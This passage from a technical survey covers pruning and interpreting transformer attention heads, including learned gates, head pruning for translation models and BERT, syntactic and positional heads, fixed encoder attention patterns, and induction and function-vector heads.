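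In the WMT decoder, self-attention heads survived mainly in the lower layers and encoder-decoder heads in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues take this to mean that the lower layers mostly model plausible Russian, and the higher layers mostly condition the output on the English source.

The order depends on the method, though. When Behnke and Heafield cut a Turkish-to-English model from 144 heads to 40, 23 of the remaining heads were in the encoder, 10 in encoder-decoder attention and 7 in decoder self-attention. They ranked heads by how strongly each focuses on a single token, not by the effect of removing it. Encoder-decoder heads may spread their attention more widely and still be indispensable.

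### Pruning early in training

Behnke and Heafield switched methods partly because Voita and colleagues' code had worked badly for them. On English-to-German, removing 22% of the heads lowered BLEU by 0.3, removing 53% lowered it by 2.0, and removing 67% lowered it by 4.3, even though they continued training for as long as the original training had taken. Changing the learning rate didn't help. They don't explain why these results differ from Voita and colleagues' English-to-Russian figures, but the difference is a reason not to treat those figures as typical.

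Their own method draws on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork whose random starting weights happen to be good ones, and which could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. If so, one should find the lucky heads early and let the model finish training without the rest. For Turkish-to-English, the procedure went as follows:

1. Train the model briefly, for 12,000 batches, and save a checkpoint.
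2. Train for another 8,000 batches and remove the eight heads with the lowest confidence, meaning the average of the largest attention weight a head gives to any token.
3. Return the remaining weights to their values at the checkpoint, and repeat from step 2 until enough heads are gone.
4. Train the remaining model to the end.

The full model averaged 22.6 BLEU over three test sets. It averaged 22.9 with 50% of the heads removed, 22.5 with 72% removed, and 21.9 with 83% removed. This is a strong form of pruning with retraining, because the model does most of its learning after the heads are removed.

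To test whether the starting weights mattered, Behnke and Heafield pruned the encoder of a small English-to-German model, then trained models of the same reduced shapes from new random weights. With 75% of the encoder heads removed, the pruned model averaged 37.0 BLEU and the one trained from new weights 36.6, against 37.2 for the full model. This gap of 0.4 was the largest, and it fell to 0.2 with 88% removed, although they write that it widens as more heads are removed. Good starting weights do seem to help, by about as much as in the experiments of Voita and colleagues.

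The speedup was larger than for BERT. When Behnke and Heafield deleted 72% of the heads outright from a Turkish-to-English model, the time to translate a test set fell from 46.8 seconds to 31.6. But finding and training an English-to-German model with 81% of its encoder heads removed took 620,000 updates, compared with 475,000 for the full model.

### Fixing the number of heads in advance

With Hard Concrete gates, one sets $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty on keeping heads, and finds out afterwards how many heads remain. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, found that number hard to control. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut one model from 30 heads to 11. In other cases, raising $\lambda$ sometimes left more heads, and no value of $\lambda$, however small, kept more than 117.

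Their alternative lets the user fix the number of heads, $K$. Each head has a learned weight, and adding random noise to it gives a score $r_h$. Simply keeping the $K$ highest scores would bring back the original problem, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the selection as it was. Li and colleagues instead make $K$ soft selections in a row:

$$g_h^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(r_h^{(k)}/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i^{(k)}/\tau)}, \qquad r_h^{(k+1)} = r_h^{(k)} + \log\left(1 - g_h^{(k)}\right), \qquad g_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_h^{(k)}$$

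Each round divides one unit of gate value among the heads, and most of it goes to the head with the highest score. The logarithm then lowers the score of any head that has already received a large share. Suppose three heads score 2, 1 and 0, with $K = 2$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The top head receives almost the whole first unit, which lowers its score to about −8, so the next unit goes to the head that scored 1. The gates always add up to $K$. The temperature $\tau$ falls during training until $K$ gates are nearly 1 and the rest nearly 0.

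Li and colleagues ran this method both with the model's weights frozen and with the weights learning alongside the gates, so their results show how much retraining contributes. They used BERT on MultiNLI (144 heads, scored by accuracy) and a German-to-English translation model (72 heads, scored by BLEU):

| Model | Heads kept | Gradient score, weights frozen | Fixed $K$, weights frozen | Fixed $K$, weights trained | Hard Concrete, weights trained |
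|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 108 | 84.19 | 82.64 | 83.95 | 84.39 |
| BERT | 48 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.22 | 83.24 |
| BERT | 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.54 | 81.02 |
| BERT | 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 79.74 | 76.91 |
| Translation | 60 | 11.18 | 32.21 | 34.83 | 34.14 |
| Translation | 24 | 0.13 | 20.40 | 33.72 | 33.44 |
| Translation | 12 | 0.05 | 3.80 | 32.74 | 32.33 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 30.33 | 29.09 |

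With the same method selecting 12 heads, the translation model scored 3.80 when its weights were frozen and 32.74 when they were retrained. Results like those of Voita and colleagues are therefore weak evidence of how many heads one could switch off in a finished model.

With frozen weights, learning the gates clearly beats the gradient score when few heads remain, but not always when more are left. BERT did better with the gradient score at 108 remaining heads, and the two methods were about equal at 48. In translation, the gradient score gave only 11.18 BLEU with a sixth of the heads removed, whereas Michel and colleagues could remove about a fifth without noticeable loss. Their model had four times as many heads, so it may have had more to spare. Li and colleagues' formula for the score also omits the rescaling within each layer, which could matter too.

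Hard Concrete gates did well here, unlike in Behnke and Heafield's rerun. The fixed-$K$ method did better than they did only when less than about a sixth of the heads remained. It also settled early on which heads to keep. With $K = 12$, the set of heads kept in BERT stopped changing after 14,000 training steps, and the model adapted to that set for the rest of training. Most of these heads were in the middle layers. In the translation model, encoder-decoder heads again lasted longest, and no encoder self-attention heads were left once the total fell below 16.

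### Gates on frozen language models

Learned gates are also useful for purposes other than shrinking a model. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted them to four models from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to find which heads a task depends on. The model's weights stay frozen, so the method learns only one number per head, and fitting takes minutes.

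A single fit is ambiguous. A gate may end near 1 because the head is needed, or because the head makes no difference and nothing moved its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore add a weak push to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

Here $y$ is the correct text after the prompt $x$, $G_h$ is the gate of head $h$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid, which grows as the gate opens. They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from the result, they run two separate fits. One uses a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open and gives values $G^+$, and the other uses a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them shut and gives $G^-$. They limit the inverse sigmoid's range to keep the push weak. In the version used in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), the push stops once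 a gate is within about 0.02 of fully open or fully shut.

The two fits sort the heads into three kinds:

| Kind of head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating (helps the task) | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering (harms the task) | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

A head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ moves in whichever direction it is pushed, so it scores 0.90 for irrelevance and 0.05 on each of the other two measures.

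On average across the models, 63.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance on a set of grammar tasks, and 64.6% did on common-sense questions. About a quarter were facilitating on both. On mathematics problems, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant. Nam and colleagues suggest that multi-step reasoning needs a broader set of heads. The mathematics answers also contain written-out reasoning and formulas, so the task combines several skills.

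To check the labels, they switched heads off in order of score, starting from the gates in $G^+$. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. Since $G^+$ is one of the two fits that produced the labels, the test confirms the labels only for that set of gates, not for the model in general.

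Repeating the fit with ten random seeds shows how much that qualification matters. In Llama 3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating on the grammar tasks in at least one run, but only 1.4% were in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. The interfering label was even less consistent. On grammar, 59.2% of heads received it in at least one run, and none received it in all ten. Apparently many different subsets of heads can do the task, and a head that is necessary in one subset is superfluous in another. A single run therefore finds one workable set of heads, and the heads it labels irrelevant are redundant only when that set is kept.

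Nam and colleagues also fitted gates to preserve one ability of Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct and destroy another. One ability was working out a word task, such as turning singulars into plurals, from examples, and the other was doing the task when given an instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was singular and plural, gates meant to preserve learning from examples cut accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates meant to do the opposite cut accuracy to 0% with examples, but also reduced it to 21% with an instruction. The two abilities depend on partly separate heads, and how separate they are varies by task.

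Other evidence also suggests that removing heads from a frozen model can help. Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that suppressing heads a task doesn't rely on can improve performance on that task. Ren and colleagues fitted Nam and colleagues' gates separately to questions that a model answered correctly and to questions it got wrong with high confidence, typically using fewer than 50 examples. Zeroing six to eight heads in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely, while accuracy on five multiple-choice tests held up.

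Other recent work uses gates to find the heads behind a particular behaviour, such as the recitation of memorized text in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026). *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) fixes the number of heads in advance, as Li and colleagues did, and selects between 2.8% and 4.2% of the heads in three models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that draw a model's answer towards a statement in its prompt. Its objective penalizes each head switched off, rather than each head kept as in Voita and colleagues' work, because the aim is to stop the behaviour while removing as little of the model as possible.

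## Heads that attend to neighbours, syntax and rare words

Pruning with learned gates shows which heads a translation model can manage with, but not what those heads do. Before pruning their models, Voita and colleagues ranked the encoder's heads by how much each contributed to the translation, checked where the highest-ranked ones attended, and found three recurring roles. Positional heads attend to the token just before or just after the current one. Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. In the third role, a single head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence.

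A head can have a recognizable role without the model depending on it. There is fairly good evidence that models depend on attention to neighbouring words, but the evidence that they depend on syntactic heads is mixed.

### Ranking heads by relevance

The ranking comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that began as a way to find which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. It starts from the score that the model gives its top choice for the next word, and works backwards, dividing that score among the numbers inside the network that produced it. Suppose a number $v$ in one layer is a sum of numbers $u$ from the layer before, each multiplied by a weight $W_{u,v}$. Each $u$ then receives a share of $v$'s relevance, $r_v$, in proportion to what it added:

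$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}, \qquad r_u = \sum_{v} w_{u \to v}\, r_v$$

The shares add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A head's relevance is the sum of the relevance of each number in its output. Voita and colleagues rescaled the heads' relevance within each layer and averaged it over all the words generated for a set of held-out sentences.

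In the toy model from earlier, the stream holds (6, 3) after the attention layer. The first number is the sum of 1 from the earlier stream, 3 from head A and 2 from head B. The second is the sum of 1, 6 and −4 from the same sources. If the two numbers have relevance 0.6 and 0.3, head A receives 0.3 from the first and 0.6 from the second, or 0.9 in total. Head B receives 0.2 and −0.4, or −0.2 in total, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the earlier stream.

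Head A's share of 0.6 is twice the relevance available from the second number, because head B cancels most of what head A added there. When contributions cancel almost exactly, the shares can become enormous. The method also ignores the network's nonlinear functions. It never removes a head, so it can't show whether other heads would have made up for a missing one.

In each encoder layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Most of these heads also had high confidence, the measure of focus that Behnke and Heafield later used for pruning. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence, so pruning by confidence would tend to remove it early.

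### Tests for the three roles

Voita and colleagues call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was always the previous or the next token. In the models they trained to translate English into Russian, German and French, every positional head was sharply focused, with its largest weight averaging above 0.8. These heads were also among the most relevant.

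Grammatically related words often stand next to each other, which complicates the test for syntactic heads. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word will find the noun most of the time without tracking grammar. Voita and colleagues ran an automatic parser on 50,000 English sentences and counted how often a head's largest attention weight linked two words in a given relation. They compared this accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the most common distance between words in that relation. A head counts as syntactic if it beats the baseline by at least 10%.

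These are the accuracies of the best head for each relation in the English-to-Russian models, in percent:

| From → to | News (WMT), best head | News, baseline | Subtitles, best head | Subtitles, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb → subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject → verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb → object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object → verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
| Noun → adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
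| Adjective → noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb → adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb → verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The evidence is clearest for objects. One head finds a verb's object 78% of the time, compared with 41% for guessing by distance, so it must be using something besides position. The evidence is much weaker for verbs and subjects in the news model, where the head finds the subject 45% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing, and barely passes the test. For adjectives, a purely positional head would do nearly as well as the best head, so the test does little to distinguish syntactic heads from positional ones.

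On subtitles, the head linking verbs to subjects reached 77%. Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because the subtitles vary more in grammatical person, which affects the form of the Russian verb. About 91% of subjects in the news data are in the third person ("she", "the minister"), compared with 47% in the subtitles.

The low-confidence head in the first layer attended to rare words. In sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common, the subtitle model's head gave its largest weight to the rarest token 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the news models, the head gave its largest weight to one of the two rarest tokens in such sentences more than half the time. All four models had a head like this, and in each it was by far the most relevant head in its layer.

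### Which roles survive pruning

Voita and colleagues then tracked these roles as they pruned the subtitle model's encoder. Every role was still present when 17 of the 48 heads were left. The gates don't use information about roles, so this is separate evidence that the roles matter.

When fewer heads remained, some roles moved to other heads. For example, positional heads took on grammatical relations, and a single head could end up with several roles. The encoder was still training, so it could rebuild a lost role in a different head. This suggests that the encoder benefits from having the role somewhere, but it is weak evidence of how much the original model depended on any one head.

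### The same roles in BERT

BERT also has heads of both kinds, although it isn't trained to translate. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four of its 144 heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next token. Most of these heads were in the lower half of the model.

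For syntax, they used newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations and took the word that received the most attention as the head's guess. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have 384 heads each, using different sentences and ignoring the direction of each link. The accuracies of the best heads, in percent, were:

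| Relation | BERT-base | Baseline (Clark) | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Baseline (Htut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 55.5 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 |

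The pattern resembles the one in the translation models, with scores far above the baseline for objects, moderately above it for subjects, and closer to it for adjectives and adverbs. Luck in picking the best of hundreds of heads explains little of the result. When Htut and colleagues tested a BERT with random weights, its best head found objects only 12.9% of the time.

No single head tracks grammar in general. The information is spread over many heads, each covering a few relations. The best head in BERT-base for all relations together scored 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% from always guessing the next word. Htut and colleagues built a full grammatical tree for each sentence from the attention weights of one head, but the trees were hardly better than those from a simple rule that links each word to its neighbour. Clark and colleagues linked 77% of words correctly with a small trained classifier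 that combined all 144 heads and also received information about the words themselves.

One BERT-base head also links different mentions of the same person or thing. It linked to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for always picking the nearest mention and 69% for hand-written rules.

These scores need cautious interpretation, because RoBERTa's heads match grammatical relations less closely than BERT's, yet RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks. Either RoBERTa handles grammar partly by other means, or it spreads grammatical processing over heads in a way that this test doesn't detect.

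Htut and colleagues also tested a BERT-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Its best head for clauses that act as subjects scored 63.0%, up from 48.1%. All the percentages for that relation are consistent with a sample of only 27 clauses, which would make the gain four clauses.

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) were more sceptical in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. When they searched BERT-base for heads linking verbs to subjects or nouns to pronouns, they found that the candidates attended to neighbouring tokens. They then selected 473 short sentences in which annotators had marked which words fill the roles in an event or state, such as who is agitated in "He was becoming agitated". To rule out simple adjacency, they kept only pairs of linked words at least two tokens apart. Two of the 144 heads gave these pairs unusually high attention.

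They then disabled each head in copies of BERT that they had fine-tuned for seven language tasks, and did not train the models further. They made the disabled head attend equally to every token instead of zeroing its output, so it still passed on an average of the values. Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any task. Two other heads, which attend to words that appear in both sentences of a pair, mattered for judging whether the sentences are similar and whether one implies the other.

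A head can match a linguistic relation and still be redundant on standard tasks. But those tasks may not depend much on the relation, and disabling one head at a time can't rule out that another head performs the same function.

### Encoders with fixed attention patterns

If most useful encoder heads attend to neighbouring words, a model may not need to learn where to attend. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, tested this by training translation models in which seven of the eight encoder heads in each layer had fixed attention weights. Three attended only to the current, previous and next token respectively. Two spread their attention over more distant words, one to the left and one to the right. The other two attended to the whole sentence, one with more weight towards the end and one with more weight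 towards the start.

The spread-out patterns use weights that grow with the cube of the position. For the token at position $i$, counting from zero, the head for the left context gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3}, \qquad j \le i-2$$

At the fifth token, for instance, the first three tokens get weights of 1/36, 8/36 and 27/36. The attention weights are fixed, but the model still learns what information each head takes from a position and how it adds that information to the residual stream.

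The eighth head in each layer learned its attention as usual. In a further version, Raganato and colleagues fixed that one as well, so that it always attended to the last token. They also trained a model with just one learned head per layer. The BLEU scores, with six encoder and six decoder layers, were:

| Encoder heads in each layer | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
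|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 29.85 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 31.05 | 29.16 |
| 8 fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 31.45 | 28.97 |
| 1 learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 28.67 | 25.03 |

With 2.9 million German and English sentence pairs, fixing every encoder head to a positional pattern lowered the score by about 0.4 BLEU. With only 133,000 Vietnamese and English pairs, it raised the score by 1.6 points in one direction and 2.8 in the other. A model may not learn even simple positional patterns well from so little data, so building them in helps. With 11.5 million German and English pairs, the model with seven fixed heads lost 0.2 BLEU in one direction and 0.6 in the other.

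A model with one learned head per layer and no other heads lost only about one BLEU point when translating between German and English. The decoder and the feed-forward layers evidently account for much of the translation quality, so the choice of encoder attention can make little difference.

Raganato and colleagues also switched off one pattern at a time in every encoder layer of the trained models, without retraining. For English to German, BLEU fell by 3.05 without the previous-word head, 2.08 without the next-word head and 1.42 without the left-context head. It fell by 0.58 without the learned head and hardly changed without the heads for the current word and the start or end of the sentence. With one decoder layer instead of six, removing the learned head lowered BLEU by 2.22, so a deeper decoder seems able to make up for a weaker encoder.

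Raganato and colleagues found that fixed heads made no difference to subject-verb agreement in English-to-German translation with six decoder layers, however far the verb was from its subject, and even with the learned head switched off. Fixed heads can't follow grammar, but the model can connect the two words in other ways, because stacked layers can pass information along in several short steps and the decoder has its own learned attention.

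The learned heads seemed to help with ambiguous words. On a test of whether the model prefers the right translation of a German word with several meanings, switching these heads off reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 81.6%. A model with eight learned heads per layer scored 83.1%, so one per layer was enough.

These results show that a translation model can work without learned syntactic heads in its encoder if it is trained with fixed patterns from the start. A model that has already developed such heads may depend on them, so the results don't establish that they could be removed without harm.

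### Whether models need their syntactic heads

The strongest evidence that syntactic attention matters comes from the training of BERT-style models. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tracked how well the best head for each syntactic relation matched the grammar of the text. This score rose abruptly during a short period when the loss was falling steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the models' grammatical ability improved in a second stage. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) uses the rapid appearance of specialized heads to mark a change in how models learn. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies the same kind of jump as the amount of training data increases, rather than as training continues.

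The order of events fits the idea that grammatical ability builds on syntactic attention, but both could result from something else the model learns at that time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* therefore suppressed syntactic attention during training, and grammatical ability did not develop normally. This is much better evidence than a correlation, but it concerns syntactic attention as a whole, so it doesn't show that a finished model needs any particular head. Discouraging attention between related words may also block other information that would normally pass between them.

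The training text influences whether such heads form. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on English Wikipedia and on altered versions of it. In the models trained on normal English, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, accounted for most of the strong attention to function words such as "the" and "of". When the researchers randomly shuffled the function words in the training text, that attention was spread over many more heads. Accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also fell, from 72.7% to 67.0%. But the altered text contains less grammatical information, which may itself have lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues also removed words from the test sentences but did not remove heads from the model, so their results show only a correlation between concentrated attention and grammatical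 ability.

Pruning a summarization model gave a less favourable result for syntactic heads. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019) applied Voita and colleagues' gates to a model that summarizes news articles, and let its weights keep training. Removing 34 of the 64 heads lowered the model's score for word overlap with reference summaries only from 38.76 to 38.67. Every positional head survived, making up almost half of the 30 heads left. The remaining heads focused less on particular parts of speech than those in the full model did. Pruning also removed a head that attended to place names, which had looked useful for summarizing news. A second model that differed only in its random starting weights never developed such a head.

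Before pruning, removing any one head didn't significantly change the score, except for a head that the model had been trained to use for copying words from the article. After pruning, six heads had a significant effect, and most of them were positional. This fits the earlier finding that heads become more important once others that do similar work are removed. But Baan and colleagues measured attention to parts of speech, such as nouns and punctuation, rather than to grammatical relations, so their results don't directly contradict those for translation.

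A head can even attend strongly to a relation that the model needs without the model using that head for it. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish three things that people might mean by a head's function:

- The head attends to a relation, which one can measure from its average attention.
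- The model needs the head to do so, in which case performance drops when the researcher forces that attention down to 1%.
- The model would benefit from more of it, in which case performance rises when the researcher forces that attention up to 99%.

Maka and colleagues studied words whose translation depends on earlier sentences, such as the English "it", which can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German. Two heads in the language model EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to relations that looked relevant to translating such words. One linked the translated pronoun to the original pronoun, and the other linked an auxiliary verb to the word in the context that determined it. Varying this attention in steps from 1% to 99% didn't change accuracy significantly at any setting. For another head, forcing more attention from the translated pronoun to the source pronoun raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage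 points from 83.1%.

They suggest that the model keeps working because other heads attend to the same relation, and they point to one such head in the next layer. They did not test this by suppressing several heads together. The relations also have more to do with resolving references than with grammar within a sentence. Still, the experiment is a clear example of a head that is interpretable but not necessary on its own.

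Attention may also contribute less to a model's predictions than its easily interpreted patterns suggest. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model restructures sentences, for instance from active to passive, in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They zeroed each head and each feed-forward block in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct next token dropped. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total drop and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each type of change, and no single head was essential.

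The split is hard to interpret. Zeroing a feed-forward block may do more spoofing damage than zeroing one head because a block is a much larger part of its layer. Removing heads one at a time also understates the combined effect of interchangeable heads. And a feed-forward block may be useful only because a head has already supplied the information it uses.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found this kind of division of labour in Pythia-1B. They used pairs of sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", while the second still needs an object, such as "her". They ran the model on one sentence, replaced a single head's output with that head's output on the other sentence, and measured how much the prediction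 changed. This is resample ablation with a closely matched text, so the change comes mostly from the one grammatical difference between the sentences.

The same three middle-layer heads had especially large effects across seven constructions of this type, including questions and relative clauses. Early feed-forward blocks process the word "who", these heads carry the information to the verb, and later feed-forward blocks turn it into a prediction. The feed-forward blocks could therefore get most of the credit in a tally like Chen and colleagues' even if the model needed the heads.

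The model had largely learned this mechanism for common constructions by training step 4,000 of 143,000. For rarer ones, such as "Who the dancer is listening to is...", the mechanism was still developing at step 10,000. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma models also used a shared mechanism across the constructions, in relatively early layers.

Some grammatical rules don't have shared heads like these. Kumon and Yanaka ran the same analysis on words such as "any", which normally need a word like "no" or "if" earlier in the sentence. The components with the largest effects differed across the eight constructions they tested, so a search for the head or group of heads responsible for that rule would give different results depending on the test sentences.

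To check that the three heads matter beyond their own examples, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor for most of the relevant sentence types where the model had room to improve. It also rose for some other rules, such as verb agreement when a phrase separates the verb from its subject, so the heads probably track sentence structure more generally. The model clearly uses these heads, but a factor of 0.8 weakens them only slightly, and Kumon and Yanaka did not report how much worse the model's grammar would be without them.

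## Heads that copy and retrieve text in generative models

It is easier to test whether a model needs its copying heads than whether it needs its syntactic heads. A researcher can give the model a text it could not have predicted, remove some heads, and check whether the model can still repeat the text or answer a question about it. Researchers have run such tests on three kinds of head in generative models. Induction heads continue a sequence from earlier in the text. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Retrieval heads bring facts from far back in a long text into the answer.

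Removing a few percent of the heads can badly damage some of these abilities, while removing the same number at random usually has little effect. But different scoring methods pick out different heads, and the highest-scoring heads are often only part of what the model uses.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "lamp fox river lamp" and has to predict the next word. Nothing in ordinary English helps, but "fox" followed "lamp" last time, so "fox" is a good guess. Two heads in different layers can work this out together:

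1. In an early layer, a previous-token head (a positional head that attends one token back) adds a mark to the residual stream at each position, recording which token came before. The position of "fox" now carries a mark for "lamp".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "lamp" encodes "lamp", and its keys encode the marks instead of the tokens themselves. The best match is therefore at "fox". If the score there is 4 and the scores at the other three positions are 0, softmax gives "fox" 95% of the attention.
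3. The induction head takes the value at "fox" and adds a vector to the residual stream that makes "fox" more probable as the next token.

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more probable.

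The mark has to be in the residual stream before the induction head's layer reads it, so a model with a single layer can't form an induction head in this way. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(a))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $a$ is a learned number for each head. The mixing serves the same function as the previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed. Deeper models with the change improved earlier in training.

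There is also evidence of a second route in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. A model that has both routes might keep copying after losing its previous-token head.

### The first ablation evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, by which they mean that the model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as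 at the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same short period of training in which in-context learning improved, in models of many sizes. This is only a correlation, and the models may have learned other ways of combining layers at the same time. Stronger evidence comes from removing heads from trained models and running the models without retraining. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

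The evidence is weaker for models that also have feed-forward layers, where removing a head can also remove what later layers would have computed from its output. Olsson and colleagues consider their ablations of these models only suggestive, and they ran none on their full-scale models. They also measured each head's effect separately, which can hide the importance of heads that do similar work.

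For large models, the evidence that induction heads contribute to more abstract learning comes partly from examples of heads that do more than literal copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test for induction heads also followed translations between English, French and German, attending to the word whose translation should come next. Another head worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make the claim plausible, but they don't show how much the model depends on such heads.

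### Learning a task from examples

"In-context learning" more often means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word after seeing ten pairs of opposites. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether this ability depends on induction heads or function-vector heads. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, built from the outputs of function-vector heads. Adding it to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

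They scored function-vector heads by an intervention. They first averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer showed the task, put the average output in place of the head's own, and measured how much this helped:

$$\text{FV}(h) = P\left(y \mid \tilde{x},\; o^{(h)} = \bar{o}^{(h)}_{\text{task}}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde{x}\right)$$

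Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer, and $\bar{o}^{(h)}_{\text{task}}$ the head's average output on the task. A head that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.15. A head's induction score is how much attention it gives to the token that should come next when a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated.

Seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters had no overlap between the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The other five had an overlap of 5–15%. The scores were still related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

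Some of the strongest induction heads also carry task information, which complicates ablation. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice. They first removed the highest-scoring heads of one kind, from 1% to 20% of all heads, then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% for the other kind. They used mean ablation with frozen weights and compared the results with removing random heads. They scored the heads on different tasks from the 19 used for testing.

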